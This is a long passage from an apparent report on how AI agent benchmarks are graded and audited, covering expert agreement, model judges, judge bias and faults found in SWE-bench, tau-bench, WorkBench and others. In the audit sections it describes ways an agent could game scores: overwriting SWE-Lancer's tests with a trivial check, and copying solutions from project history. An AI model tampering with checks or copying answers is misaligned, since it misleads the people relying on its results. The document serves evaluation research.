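A missing PDF deserves a zero, because an orchestra can't play from a MIDI file. A zero for a missing screenshot is harder to defend, because a conductor has no use for one. The screenshot is probably required to prove that the agent worked in the notation software. In a related ALE task on sound design, a model judge checks a screenshot for evidence of real work, such as notes entered in the editor. One can also argue that the agent should lose credit because the brief asked for the file and following instructions is part of the job.

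But a screenshot is poor proof of work. Sun and colleagues report that the agent found a Dorico project that matched the piece and then exported the MIDI file. If the project was already on the machine, the agent may have transcribed nothing, and a screenshot of that project would still have looked perfect. So the agent may have deserved the zero, but for a reason that the gate doesn't test. A log of the agent's actions would be better evidence, and it wouldn't depend on the agent saving a picture.

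A fairer rule would reserve gates for faults that make the deliverable useless or harmful to the person who asked for it. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes two such gates. In a benchmark of office automation, an agent gets zero if it breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. In a legal benchmark, a memo that satisfies every criterion still gets zero if it contains a material fabrication. A law firm would probably reject such a memo too. Agents could lose just a few points for missing paperwork, and benchmark makers could publish how many zeros came from each gate, so that readers can distinguish agents that can't transcribe music from agents that forget a file.

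Grading programs are consistent, which is useful when they are right. But a faulty program makes the same mistake every time, so running the test again won't reveal the fault. Some of these faults have been found only after a benchmark's release.

### Experts who compare deliverables blind

No program can decide whether a care plan is sensible or whether a sales presentation is persuasive, so Patwardhan and colleagues rely on blind rankings by experts from the relevant occupation. Experts can notice flaws that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as an awkward structure or an irrelevant page.

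Grading one model this way would take one person about a year of full-time work. Each model produced three deliverables for each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each deliverable, for a total of 1,980 comparisons at more than an hour each.

The experts also disagreed. The agreement figures for GDPval, 71 percent between experts and 66 percent between experts and an automated grader, have an unusual definition. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

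1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss scores 0.5. If three experts give a win, a tie and a loss on one deliverable, the three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.33. Patwardhan and colleagues average over the pairs for each deliverable and then over all deliverables. Unrounded, agreement is 70.8 percent between two experts and 65.7 percent between an expert and the automated grader.

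So a score of 71 percent means that the share of pairs returning the same verdict could be anywhere from 42 percent, if every disagreement involved a tie, to 71 percent, if none did. A grader who called every comparison a tie without opening a file would score at least 50 percent on this measure. The automated grader covers about three quarters of the distance from that floor to the experts' level of agreement, which is less impressive than a five-point gap sounds.

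*Cohen's kappa* is a standard way to allow for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose graders had only two choices and picked each half the time. Chance agreement would be 0.5, and observed agreement of 71 percent would give a kappa of (0.71 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.42. This is not GDPval's actual kappa, because its graders could also declare a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable for their ordered scores. Weighted versions of kappa handle ordered scores, but calculating one would require the shares of wins, ties and losses.

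Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each pass 90 percent of deliverables at random will agree 82 percent of the time.

### Style as a giveaway

A blind comparison works only if the graders can't tell who made each deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content alone, because the experts were supposed to judge those too. Some deliverables may therefore have been recognisable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. More than half of the PDFs from GPT-5 also contained stray black squares.

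An expert who spots a machine's work may judge it more harshly, or more generously if they expect it to be accurate. The direction of the bias is unknown. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts carefully, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Experts may have preferred the better documents or found it harder to recognise the model's work. Asking graders to guess the source after giving their verdict would show how often the blinding failed.

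### What a human baseline establishes

A win in GDPval means that an expert preferred the agent's deliverable to one professional's version of the same work. This is a meaningful standard that doesn't require anyone to define quality, and it guards against holding agents to a level that people don't reach. But the standard is relative, so an agent can win with a bad report if the professional's is slightly worse. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the value and energy cost of AI work on the GDPval tasks, points out that such a comparison doesn't establish absolute quality and that the experts' deliverables may contain errors.

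A loss doesn't mean the work was unusable either. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29 percent of the losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3 percent were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. In 23 percent of cases, they thought the model's version was better. The remainder, nearly half, were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate counts an ugly slide and a dangerous diagnosis equally, although an employer would care far more about the diagnosis.

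GDPval's score adds ties to wins, so an agent exactly as good as the professionals would score 50 percent plus half the tie rate. If one comparison in ten were a tie, parity would be 55 percent. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original results, scored 47.6 percent, so it was probably a little further from parity than a reader who took 50 percent as parity would think.

The result also depends on who supplies the human baseline. GDPval's professionals had written the tasks themselves, so they knew exactly what each request meant, which gave them an advantage over other professionals. But a baseline from experts who work without AI can be too weak, because many professionals now use it. Zeinali and colleagues collected a second set of deliverables from experts who used Claude, and these experts took about 23 percent less time on average. GLM 5.2, an open model, matched or beat them about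 half as often as it did experts who worked without AI. Different people produced the two sets, and a model judged the comparisons, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, a firm that wants to replace someone who already uses AI should expect much less from an agent than a comparison with unaided experts suggests.

### Rubrics for model judges

Model judges are cheap enough to grade every run of every new agent. Benchmark designers usually make them reliable by breaking quality into small criteria. In JobBench, Li and colleagues require each criterion to make sense on its own, have a pass-or-fail answer, refer to a verifiable fact or calculation, and name what to check so precisely that two graders couldn't reasonably differ. They found that ambiguous wording was the main reason different model judges disagreed about the same answer.

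The criterion "the memo gives the notice period as 60 days" would satisfy these rules and is much easier to grade than "the memo is well argued", which would break them. But a memo could meet a dozen criteria like the first and still give foolish advice.

Benchmark makers also have to decide how to combine the criteria. In APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues pass a deliverable only if it meets all of them. In JobBench, Li and colleagues arrange an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task in weighted chains, and an agent earns a chain's weight only if it meets every criterion in the chain. For example, a chain about polluted water might require the correct legal threshold, measurements and list of affected towns. An agent that names the right towns but uses the wrong threshold gets no credit for the chain. If a task has three chains with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the agent completes the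 first and last, it scores 0.7.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a third approach, used in a Google DeepMind benchmark for work with blueprints, X-rays and other visual material. Each task has an average of 71.4 criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, and the score is the weighted share that the agent meets. The benchmark records which criteria depend on earlier ones but grades each separately, so a correct conclusion can earn credit even if the reasoning behind it fails.

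Requiring both the method and the result to be correct is closer to professional standards, because a wrong method produces a correct figure only by luck. But when an answer must meet every criterion to pass, an error in grading one criterion can change the result for the whole answer. *VADE* (2026), which includes finance and law tasks, used this rule. A judge and human reviewers agreed on 96.7 percent of 632 individual criteria but on only 81.7 percent of the 60 complete answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 for the criteria and 0.63 for the complete answers.

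The same arithmetic applies to APEX-Agents. Its judge wrongly failed 1.9 percent of the criteria that experts had passed. If such mistakes are independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria has about a 93 percent chance of passing (0.981⁴), so around one perfect answer in 14 would fail. Vidgen and colleagues later ran the judge on all 480 of the experts' reference outputs, and it made no mistakes. This suggests that the true error rate is lower, at least for answers written as an expert would write them, though agents may phrase correct answers less conventionally.

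ALE's few model judges answer narrowly worded questions about images. To check that a game was built in RPG Maker XP, for example, the judge looks for an orange circle in the corner of the window. The circle is easy to verify but also easy to fake. Other questions require an overall judgement of quality even though the answer is yes or no, such as whether a 3D object is "coherent and complete enough to pass".

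### How to validate a judge

The basic way to check a judge is to have experts grade a sample of deliverables without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two sets of grades. The comparison should show false passes and false fails separately, along with how often experts agree with one another, because disagreement among experts limits how closely a judge can match them.

| Benchmark | Who checked the judge | Result |
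|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Experts, on 747 verdicts from 60 tasks | 98.5% accuracy; 1.3% false passes, 1.9% false fails |
| MKA | Three experts on each of 50 deliverables | 96.2% agreement with experts; experts agreed with one another 99.8% |
| JobBench | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5 | Average scores within 0.7 points |

The counts published for APEX-Agents give a kappa of about 0.96, and Singh and colleagues report 0.91 for MKA, both very high. The JobBench comparison is much weaker evidence, because two judges can give an agent the same average while disagreeing about which work was good, and two models can both make a mistake that any accountant would notice. Li and colleagues used the cheaper judge because it cut the cost of grading a full run from around $40 to $2.

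High agreement shows only that the judge applies the rubric as experts do, even if the rubric is bad. Experts separately tested the APEX-Agents rubrics by carrying out 96 of the benchmark's tasks from scratch. Vidgen and colleagues found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or metadata in 10 percent of those tasks, then corrected similar problems elsewhere in the benchmark.

Agreement also depends on the type of question. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compared a judge with the answers experts agreed on after settling their disagreements about news and other sources. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, the judge scored 0.97 on whether a source was state-controlled but 0.81 on which of six types it belonged to. Settling disagreements first gives the judge a clear target, but the test then leaves out the cases on which experts remained divided.

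The grading scale matters too. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts rated whether models had revised eligibility criteria correctly. When ratings were on a scale from 0 to 4, the judge's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.69. With yes-or-no ratings, its kappa was only 0.29, with a wide margin of error. Yes-or-no grading works well for factual criteria, but badly when the grader has to mark a partly right answer as right or wrong.

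### Whether judges favour their relatives

A model used as a grader may score work higher when it resembles the model's own. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which uses GPT-5, agreed less with experts about deliverables from capable OpenAI models. This may be partly because good deliverables are harder to rank, since experts also agreed less with one another about the stronger models. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on models from other companies, so a bias toward related models is probably part of the explanation.

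In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash was the judge and also had the top score, one point ahead of GPT-5.2. Vidgen and colleagues checked for favouritism and found one false pass among 84 criteria used to grade its own work, a rate similar to that of the other models they checked. With so few criteria, the true rate could be as high as 6 percent, so the check rules out a large bias, but a smaller one could still account for the one-point lead.

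Singh and colleagues, who work for Google, chose an OpenAI model as their judge to avoid favouring Gemini. They argue that the judge didn't favour OpenAI either, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. This argument is weak, because a biased judge could have raised GPT-6 Astra's score and still left it last. The judge's agreement with human experts is better evidence against bias.

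Another remedy is to use judges from several companies. *AA-Briefcase*, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of long business projects, uses one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only one of them grades each criterion, and it is the same one for every agent. This limits any judge's favouritism to the criteria it grades and keeps the comparison between agents consistent, but the other judges can't overrule a mistake.

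### GDPval without the experts

OpenAI published 220 of GDPval's tasks, and other researchers have used them with models in place of the human graders. The results share the benchmark's name but measure different things. For *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts how long tasks take people, Gemini 3 Pro graded each deliverable from 1 to 5 without seeing the professional's version, and a 4 counted as success. The paper calls this at best a proxy for experts' preferences. Zeinali and colleagues still compared each deliverable with a professional's, but used a small Gemini model as the judge.

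The best-known version is GDPval-AA, from Artificial Analysis. A panel of model judges compares deliverables from two AI models without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64 percent of the time.

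| Version | Grader | What the grader compares with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Human experts | A professional's deliverable | Share of wins and ties |
| Zeinali and colleagues | One model | A professional's deliverable, made with or without AI | Share of wins and ties |
| *BRIDGE* | One model | Nothing; a scale from 1 to 5 | Share rated 4 or higher |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | A panel of models | Other models' deliverables | Elo rating |

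Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied. A model with a ten-point lead is expected to win only 51 percent of the time.

The ratings also contain no direct comparison with people. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki page, the June 2026 version set the work of human experts at about 1000. The current version fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so subtracting the earlier human score of 1000 from a current rating of 1866 would mix two scales. GDPval-AA is useful for choosing between models, but finding out whether any of them does the work as well as a professional requires the original, direct comparison with people.

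It is uncertain how far model judges can stand in for experts on these tasks. Zeinali and colleagues had three models judge the same comparisons, and pairs of them agreed 72 to 77 percent of the time. Their main judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72 percent), but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 84 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 71 percent agreement between GDPval's experts, because only the GDPval figure gives half credit for ties.

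### Is expert disagreement noise?

Singh and colleagues used GDPval's measure of agreement, and their experts reached 99.8 percent, compared with 71 percent for GDPval's experts. A rubric surely prevents some oversights, but the two groups were also doing different jobs, so the gap doesn't show that experts disagree mostly because they are careless, or that a good rubric fixes this. GDPval's experts decided which of two deliverables was better overall, while MKA's experts checked whether a deliverable contained particular things, often with the expected value written into the criterion.

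Whoever wrote an MKA rubric had already decided what mattered and how much. Another expert might have decided differently, so the disagreement may have shifted from grading to writing the rubric, and the 99.8 percent figure doesn't measure disagreement there.

There is a good case for treating disagreement between graders as noise. Graders get tired and can easily miss a wrong formula in a spreadsheet that took someone a day to build. Whether the formula is correct doesn't depend on how they vote. On this view, the remedy is to use more graders per deliverable, or to hold a discussion in which those who missed the error can change their minds.

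The opposing view is that professionals want different things from the same piece of work. One lawyer prefers a memo that covers every risk, and another wants a single page with a recommendation. Neither is wrong, and averaging their verdicts produces a standard that neither holds. Some evidence supports this view. *RECITE*'s experts worked from a fixed rubric, and their agreement still ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.82. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), two people ranked test questions by their relevance to work. They agreed less when applying the idea of AI that assists workers, which was less sharply defined than the idea of AI that replaces them. With only two people and 28 questions, this result is only suggestive.

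The dispute affects what a score means. Suppose that every comparison has a correct verdict, that graders choose between two options, and that each grader independently gets it wrong 17.6 percent of the time. Two graders would then agree 71 percent of the time. An agent that truly deserved to win 30 percent of its comparisons would appear to win 0.3 × 0.824 + 0.7 × 0.176, or about 37 percent. Random errors pull every score towards 50 percent, and adding more comparisons doesn't help unless the makers combine several verdicts on each deliverable. But if the disagreement is a real difference in taste, 37 percent needs no correction. It is the chance that a randomly chosen professional would prefer the agent's work. (In GDPval, experts agreed more about weaker models, so the distortion at the bottom of the table is probably smaller than this example implies.)

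Benchmark makers could find out how much of the disagreement between graders is noise and how much comes from different standards by asking some graders to repeat a comparison a few weeks later. A grader who often reverses their own verdict is producing noise, while one who sticks to it and still differs from a colleague probably has a different standard. Showing graders each other's reasons would also help, because a grader will usually concede an overlooked error but won't give up a preference for short memos.

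A benchmark should settle graders' disagreements about facts and report their disagreements about quality. Most scores now don't show either. Two agents could each win half of their comparisons, one because every expert prefers its work on half of the tasks, the other because the experts split evenly on every task. A firm could give the first agent the kinds of task it wins and do the rest itself. With the second agent, whether the work was judged good would depend on which partner read it. Publishing how the graders voted on each task would let the firm see this difference.

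## Audits after release: faults found in reviewed benchmarks

Even a carefully written and reviewed benchmark can contain faults that other people discover only when they use it. An *audit* re-examines the tasks and graders after release. Auditors have evidence that the original reviewers lacked, most importantly the recorded attempts of many agents, some far more capable than any that existed when the benchmark came out.

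### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues built their definitions of task validity and outcome validity into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, a set of yes-or-no checks that anyone can apply to a benchmark whose code is public. It has three parts:

- *Task validity* covers the tools, the environment and the set-up. For example, the makers should clear away all traces of the previous task and keep the agent away from the answers.
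- *Outcome validity* covers the grader, and the checks depend on what the agent produces. Tests of a program should include unusual inputs. A grader of written answers shouldn't pass an agent that lists every possible answer.
- *Benchmark reporting* covers what the makers publish, including known flaws, the likely effect of those flaws on scores, and the results of trivial agents for comparison.

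Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. A failed check doesn't prove that scores are wrong, so they also ran experiments to measure the flaws' effects on scores.

| Benchmark | Fault | Possible effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (customer service), airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every task in which it should refuse a request | 38 points too high |
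| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100 percent without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (desktop computers), browser tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

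The best-known example is tau-bench. In 38 percent of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome in these tasks is an unchanged booking database, and the grader checks little else. A program that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38 percent, compared with 35 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o.

The grader can't distinguish a refusal from no response. A nop run, which submits nothing, would have revealed this before release. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would be wrong, because an agent that read the rules and refused politely deserved its credit.

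The SWE-Lancer figure also needs careful reading, because it shows that an agent could tamper with the tests, not that any agent on the leaderboard had done so. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could replace the archive's contents without the password, for example with a test that only checks whether 1 equals 1.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. One type of attack makes a database pause, and the grader detected it by searching the database's log for the pause command. But the command could appear there without having run, which inflated scores by 32.5 points.

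### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench shows how much a strict review can miss. In 2024, OpenAI had three software developers examine each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark. Each developer gave a problem one rating from 0 to 3 for an underspecified problem statement and another for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 for either fault. This rule and reports of other major issues removed 68.3 percent of the problems. About 540 remained, and OpenAI selected 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified.

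The review had two weaknesses despite its strict rule. The developers had time to study the code, but they weren't necessarily experts in the projects they examined. They also rated only two faults, both of which make good solutions fail, and the only place to report a test that was too easy to pass was an optional comment.

OpenAI re-examined part of SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It chose the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems.

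This figure applies only to the 138 tasks the audit covered. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Few of the 362 unaudited tasks can be impossible, since o3 solved them reliably, but some may have tests that are too lenient.

About 49 of the 82 flawed tasks had tests that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one, from the Python tool Pylint, the tests import a function named "get_annotation". The problem statement never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. About 26 others had tests for features missing from the problem statement. One of these came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues. The agent was given a description of only one, but the tests covered all three.

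If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. But GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so the limit isn't that firm. OpenAI took those passes as a sign of contamination. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark).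 In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

The faults were mainly of four kinds:

- *Overly strict tests* reject working code because of a detail that the instructions don't specify.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out a requirement that the agent can't reasonably infer but the tests enforce.
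- *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. An agent that followed the instructions would fail.

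Agents can pass some broken tasks. The engineers identified low-coverage tests as the most common issue in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. About 25 percent more had faults that should mostly make honest work fail. If nobody could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75 percent, but the best agent had reached 80.3 percent, so it must have passed dozens of tasks that the engineers considered unfair. A pass on such a task is as hard to interpret as a failure, because the agent may have guessed the missing detail or learned the project's habits, and some models are known to have copied solutions from a project's history.

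The true number of broken tasks could be higher than either count, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed. Reviewing even 50 of these would have helped show how many faults the filter missed.

OpenAI attributes many of the problems to where the tasks came from. Developers write a test to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to make it accept every other valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for benchmarks. This would probably make the tests fairer, but the tasks would lose some of the authenticity that made SWE-bench attractive.

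### Why faults matter more as agents improve

Better agents leave fewer tasks unsolved, so broken ones make up more of what remains, as the earlier example of 100 tasks showed. In general, if *b* of a benchmark's *N* tasks are impossible to pass and an agent solves a fraction *p* of the sound ones, the share of its failures that come from broken tasks is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *p*)(*N* − *b*)).

For 25 impossible tasks among 500, the formula gives:

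| Sound tasks solved | Failures on sound tasks | All failures | Share due to broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 285 | 310 | 8% |
| 80% | 95 | 120 | 21% |
| 95% | 24 | 49 | 51% |
| 99% | 5 | 30 | 84% |

When an agent solves 40 percent of the sound tasks, the benchmark's makers could reasonably ignore the broken ones. When it solves 95 percent, a developer who studies its failures to improve it will waste about half of the effort on broken tasks. The faults also make the differences between good agents look smaller. An agent that solves 99 percent of the sound tasks makes about a fifth as many real mistakes as one that solves 95 percent, but it has more than half as many recorded failures.

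As agents improved, the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified could account for a larger share of their failures. At the benchmark's release, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the tasks and failed 334, so the 82 flawed tasks could explain at most a quarter of its failures. An agent that solves 80.9 percent fails about 96 tasks, and the same 82 could explain up to 86 percent of those failures. The 2024 review missed so many faults partly because most tasks that agents failed then were too hard for them, so a failure was weak evidence of a fault in the task.

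The makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 checked its 89 tasks before release with human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found 28 tasks that still needed repair. They ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions, and individual scores changed by up to 12 points. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so these agents usually failed them in either version, and some repairs made the tests stricter.

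The order of the agents barely changed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.958, where 1 means identical, and no agent moved more than three places. In this case, the faults weakened claims about how much work agents can do more than claims about which agent is better.

Twelve of the 28 tasks had faults that no review before release could have found, because the tasks depended on software packages, websites or online services that later changed. Buchanan and colleagues therefore recommend auditing benchmarks repeatedly, numbering their versions and publishing a record of every change.

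### Workplace and computer-use benchmarks

Audits outside programming have found similar faults. The cleanest way to measure their effect is to keep the agent the same and change only the benchmark. Styles and Miller (2026) did this in *WorkBench Revisited* with WorkBench, a benchmark they had helped to create two years earlier. Its 690 office tasks involve email, calendars, customer records and similar data. After corrections, GPT-4's score rose from 49 to 57 percent.

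The researchers changed the correct answer or the wording in 56 tasks (8 percent). Including changes to the grader, the fixes affected about 14 percent of the tasks. Their examples all involve good work that the old version marked wrong:

- A task asked the agent to move a meeting back by two hours, which would have made it end at 18:30. The same task said that no meeting could end after 18:00, so an agent that correctly refused got no credit.
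- Some instructions said "more than" when the answer key had used "less than".
- A task asked who had the fewest overdue tasks, but the answer key left out everyone who had none.

WorkBench generated ten tasks from each template, so a mistake in one line could spoil several tasks. Agents that copied the text exactly failed all ten tasks that required sending a given email, because the prompt displayed line breaks as code.

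Styles and Miller attribute the eight-point rise to a fairer benchmark, but some of it may come from changes that made the tasks easier. They also improved the tool descriptions and let one search return 200 results instead of five. Some tasks were impossible without the search change, but clearer descriptions remove a difficulty that agents might meet in a real office.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents collect data from several sources, load it into a database and calculate new tables from it. The audit began with 81 tasks in which the grader had rejected an agent's tables, marking a total of 660 columns as incorrect. A language model investigated each of these columns by trying to write a database query that would reproduce the expected values, and a data engineer checked all of its reports.

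The benchmark was at fault in 218 of the columns (33 percent):

- In 156, the agent's values were equivalent to the expected ones. For example, the agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441 and the grader wanted 4.41, the same rate as a percentage.
- In 32, the description was ambiguous. A football team's "2010 season" could have started in 2009 or 2010.
- In 30, no reasonable reading of the task led to the expected values. One column was supposed to identify posts by the "most influential user", but the reference treated users with a reputation score of exactly 995 as the most influential, although others had scores above 87,000.

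The change in score is a better measure of the faults' effect than the number of tasks affected, which makes the problem look much worse. Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7 percent) had at least one benchmark fault, but in 55 of those the agent also made a real mistake and deserved to fail. After corrections, the agent's success rate rose from 22.66 to 32.51 percent. A second agent, which had been about 2.5 points behind, rose to the same score.

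Some faults had no clear remedy. Three engineers independently wrote queries for the 30 columns with wrong reference values, and on average any two of them got the same result only 57.8 percent of the time. Zanoli and colleagues therefore deleted these columns. They kept the 32 ambiguous ones because they think agents should be able to handle unclear requests. That is reasonable if the agent can ask what "2010 season" means, but otherwise it may make a defensible choice and still fail.

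Computer-use benchmarks, in which agents operate websites and desktop programs, have faulty graders and broken tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged each attempt from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those the models disagreed on.

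Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3 percent) were wrong. The agent had completed the task in 16 of these cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. With this sample size, the true share could be between about 10 and 22 percent.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Good work marked wrong | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
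| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

AssistantBench's five broken tasks depended on the open web. One OSWorld task required a battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The 24 WorkArena failures examined revealed no faults, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could still be around 12 percent.

These errors have a moderate effect on the overall score. If an agent fails 40 percent of its tasks and 10.7 percent of those failures are good work, its score should be about four points higher. Broken tasks don't add to that, because nobody knows whether the agent could have completed a working version.

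*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) audited nine benchmarks for errors in both directions. In these benchmarks, a model or agent applies written rules to a case, such as a tax return or an expense request. Where they could, Xiao and Cai corrected the answer key or the grader and marked the same responses again, so any change in the score came only from the correction.

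The most striking errors were in a set of tax questions from LegalBench. The grader deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both errors, each of three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and the first-place model fell to last. In another tax benchmark, RuleArena, 27 of the 300 reference answers were wrong because it didn't apply an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero on one line of a form.

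Other errors made scores too high. In a budget task from TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, the agent must tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether they can afford it. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusions about affordability, and the grader gave them full credit. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allowed at most an hour between requests, but its grader accepted gaps of up to 24 hours.

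ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, averaged a model's scores only over the questions to which it gave a usable answer. One model gave no usable answer to 53 of 285 questions, and its score fell from 58.0 to 47.2 percent when these counted as zero. The original method had made this model look almost as good as one that answered every question.

Xiao and Cai deliberately chose the benchmarks and many of the cases, so their audit proves that these faults exist but doesn't show how common they are. They also wrote the bad budget replies and the bad schedule themselves, so it is unknown how often real agents benefit from those two faults. No domain experts helped them interpret the rules.

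### How well AI models find faults

People can't easily read thousands of tasks with all their files and tests, so researchers have started to use language models to audit benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that gives a model each task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and environment details, and asks it to find contradictions between them. The model must cite evidence and rate the severity of each problem, and a person then decides whether the problem is real.

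This approach suits faults that show up only when files are compared. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, one task told agents to use one file of heart measurements, but the reference solution used a different file. Another task asked for a list of drugs written as chemical codes, but the grader searched for their ordinary names. Reviewers had missed both faults. The benchmark's authors confirmed these and ten others.

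Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard against human experts on 50 biology tasks in which specialists had already corrected 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20 for less than $15 in total. But the five models also produced 383 findings, almost eight per task and many of them duplicates, so the main burden is the time experts need to check them.

The models and the experts missed different problems. In one task, the reference solution left out two biological samples, with no note of the omission. All five models flagged this, but the experts didn't, perhaps because they knew a good scientific reason for leaving the samples out. The models were weaker on issues that depended on a field's conventions.

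Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their auditor is an agent that can open files and run commands. It can work from the task files alone or also read records of earlier attempts. It reported major problems in 25.7 percent of the tasks when it used the task files alone. The rate was 20.6 percent for benchmarks of agents and tool use, and 38.4 percent for eight benchmarks of professional work.

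The reliability of such figures depends on what share of the real faults the auditor finds and what share of the faults it reports are real.

| Audit | Known faults found | Reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, best single model | 54% | – |
| Tu and colleagues, five models together | 83% | – |
| Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | 67% of 21 faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 73% of 56 major problems |
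| Buchanan and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 71% of 28 repaired tasks | 57% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, tasks from other benchmarks | – | 86% of 14 flagged tasks |

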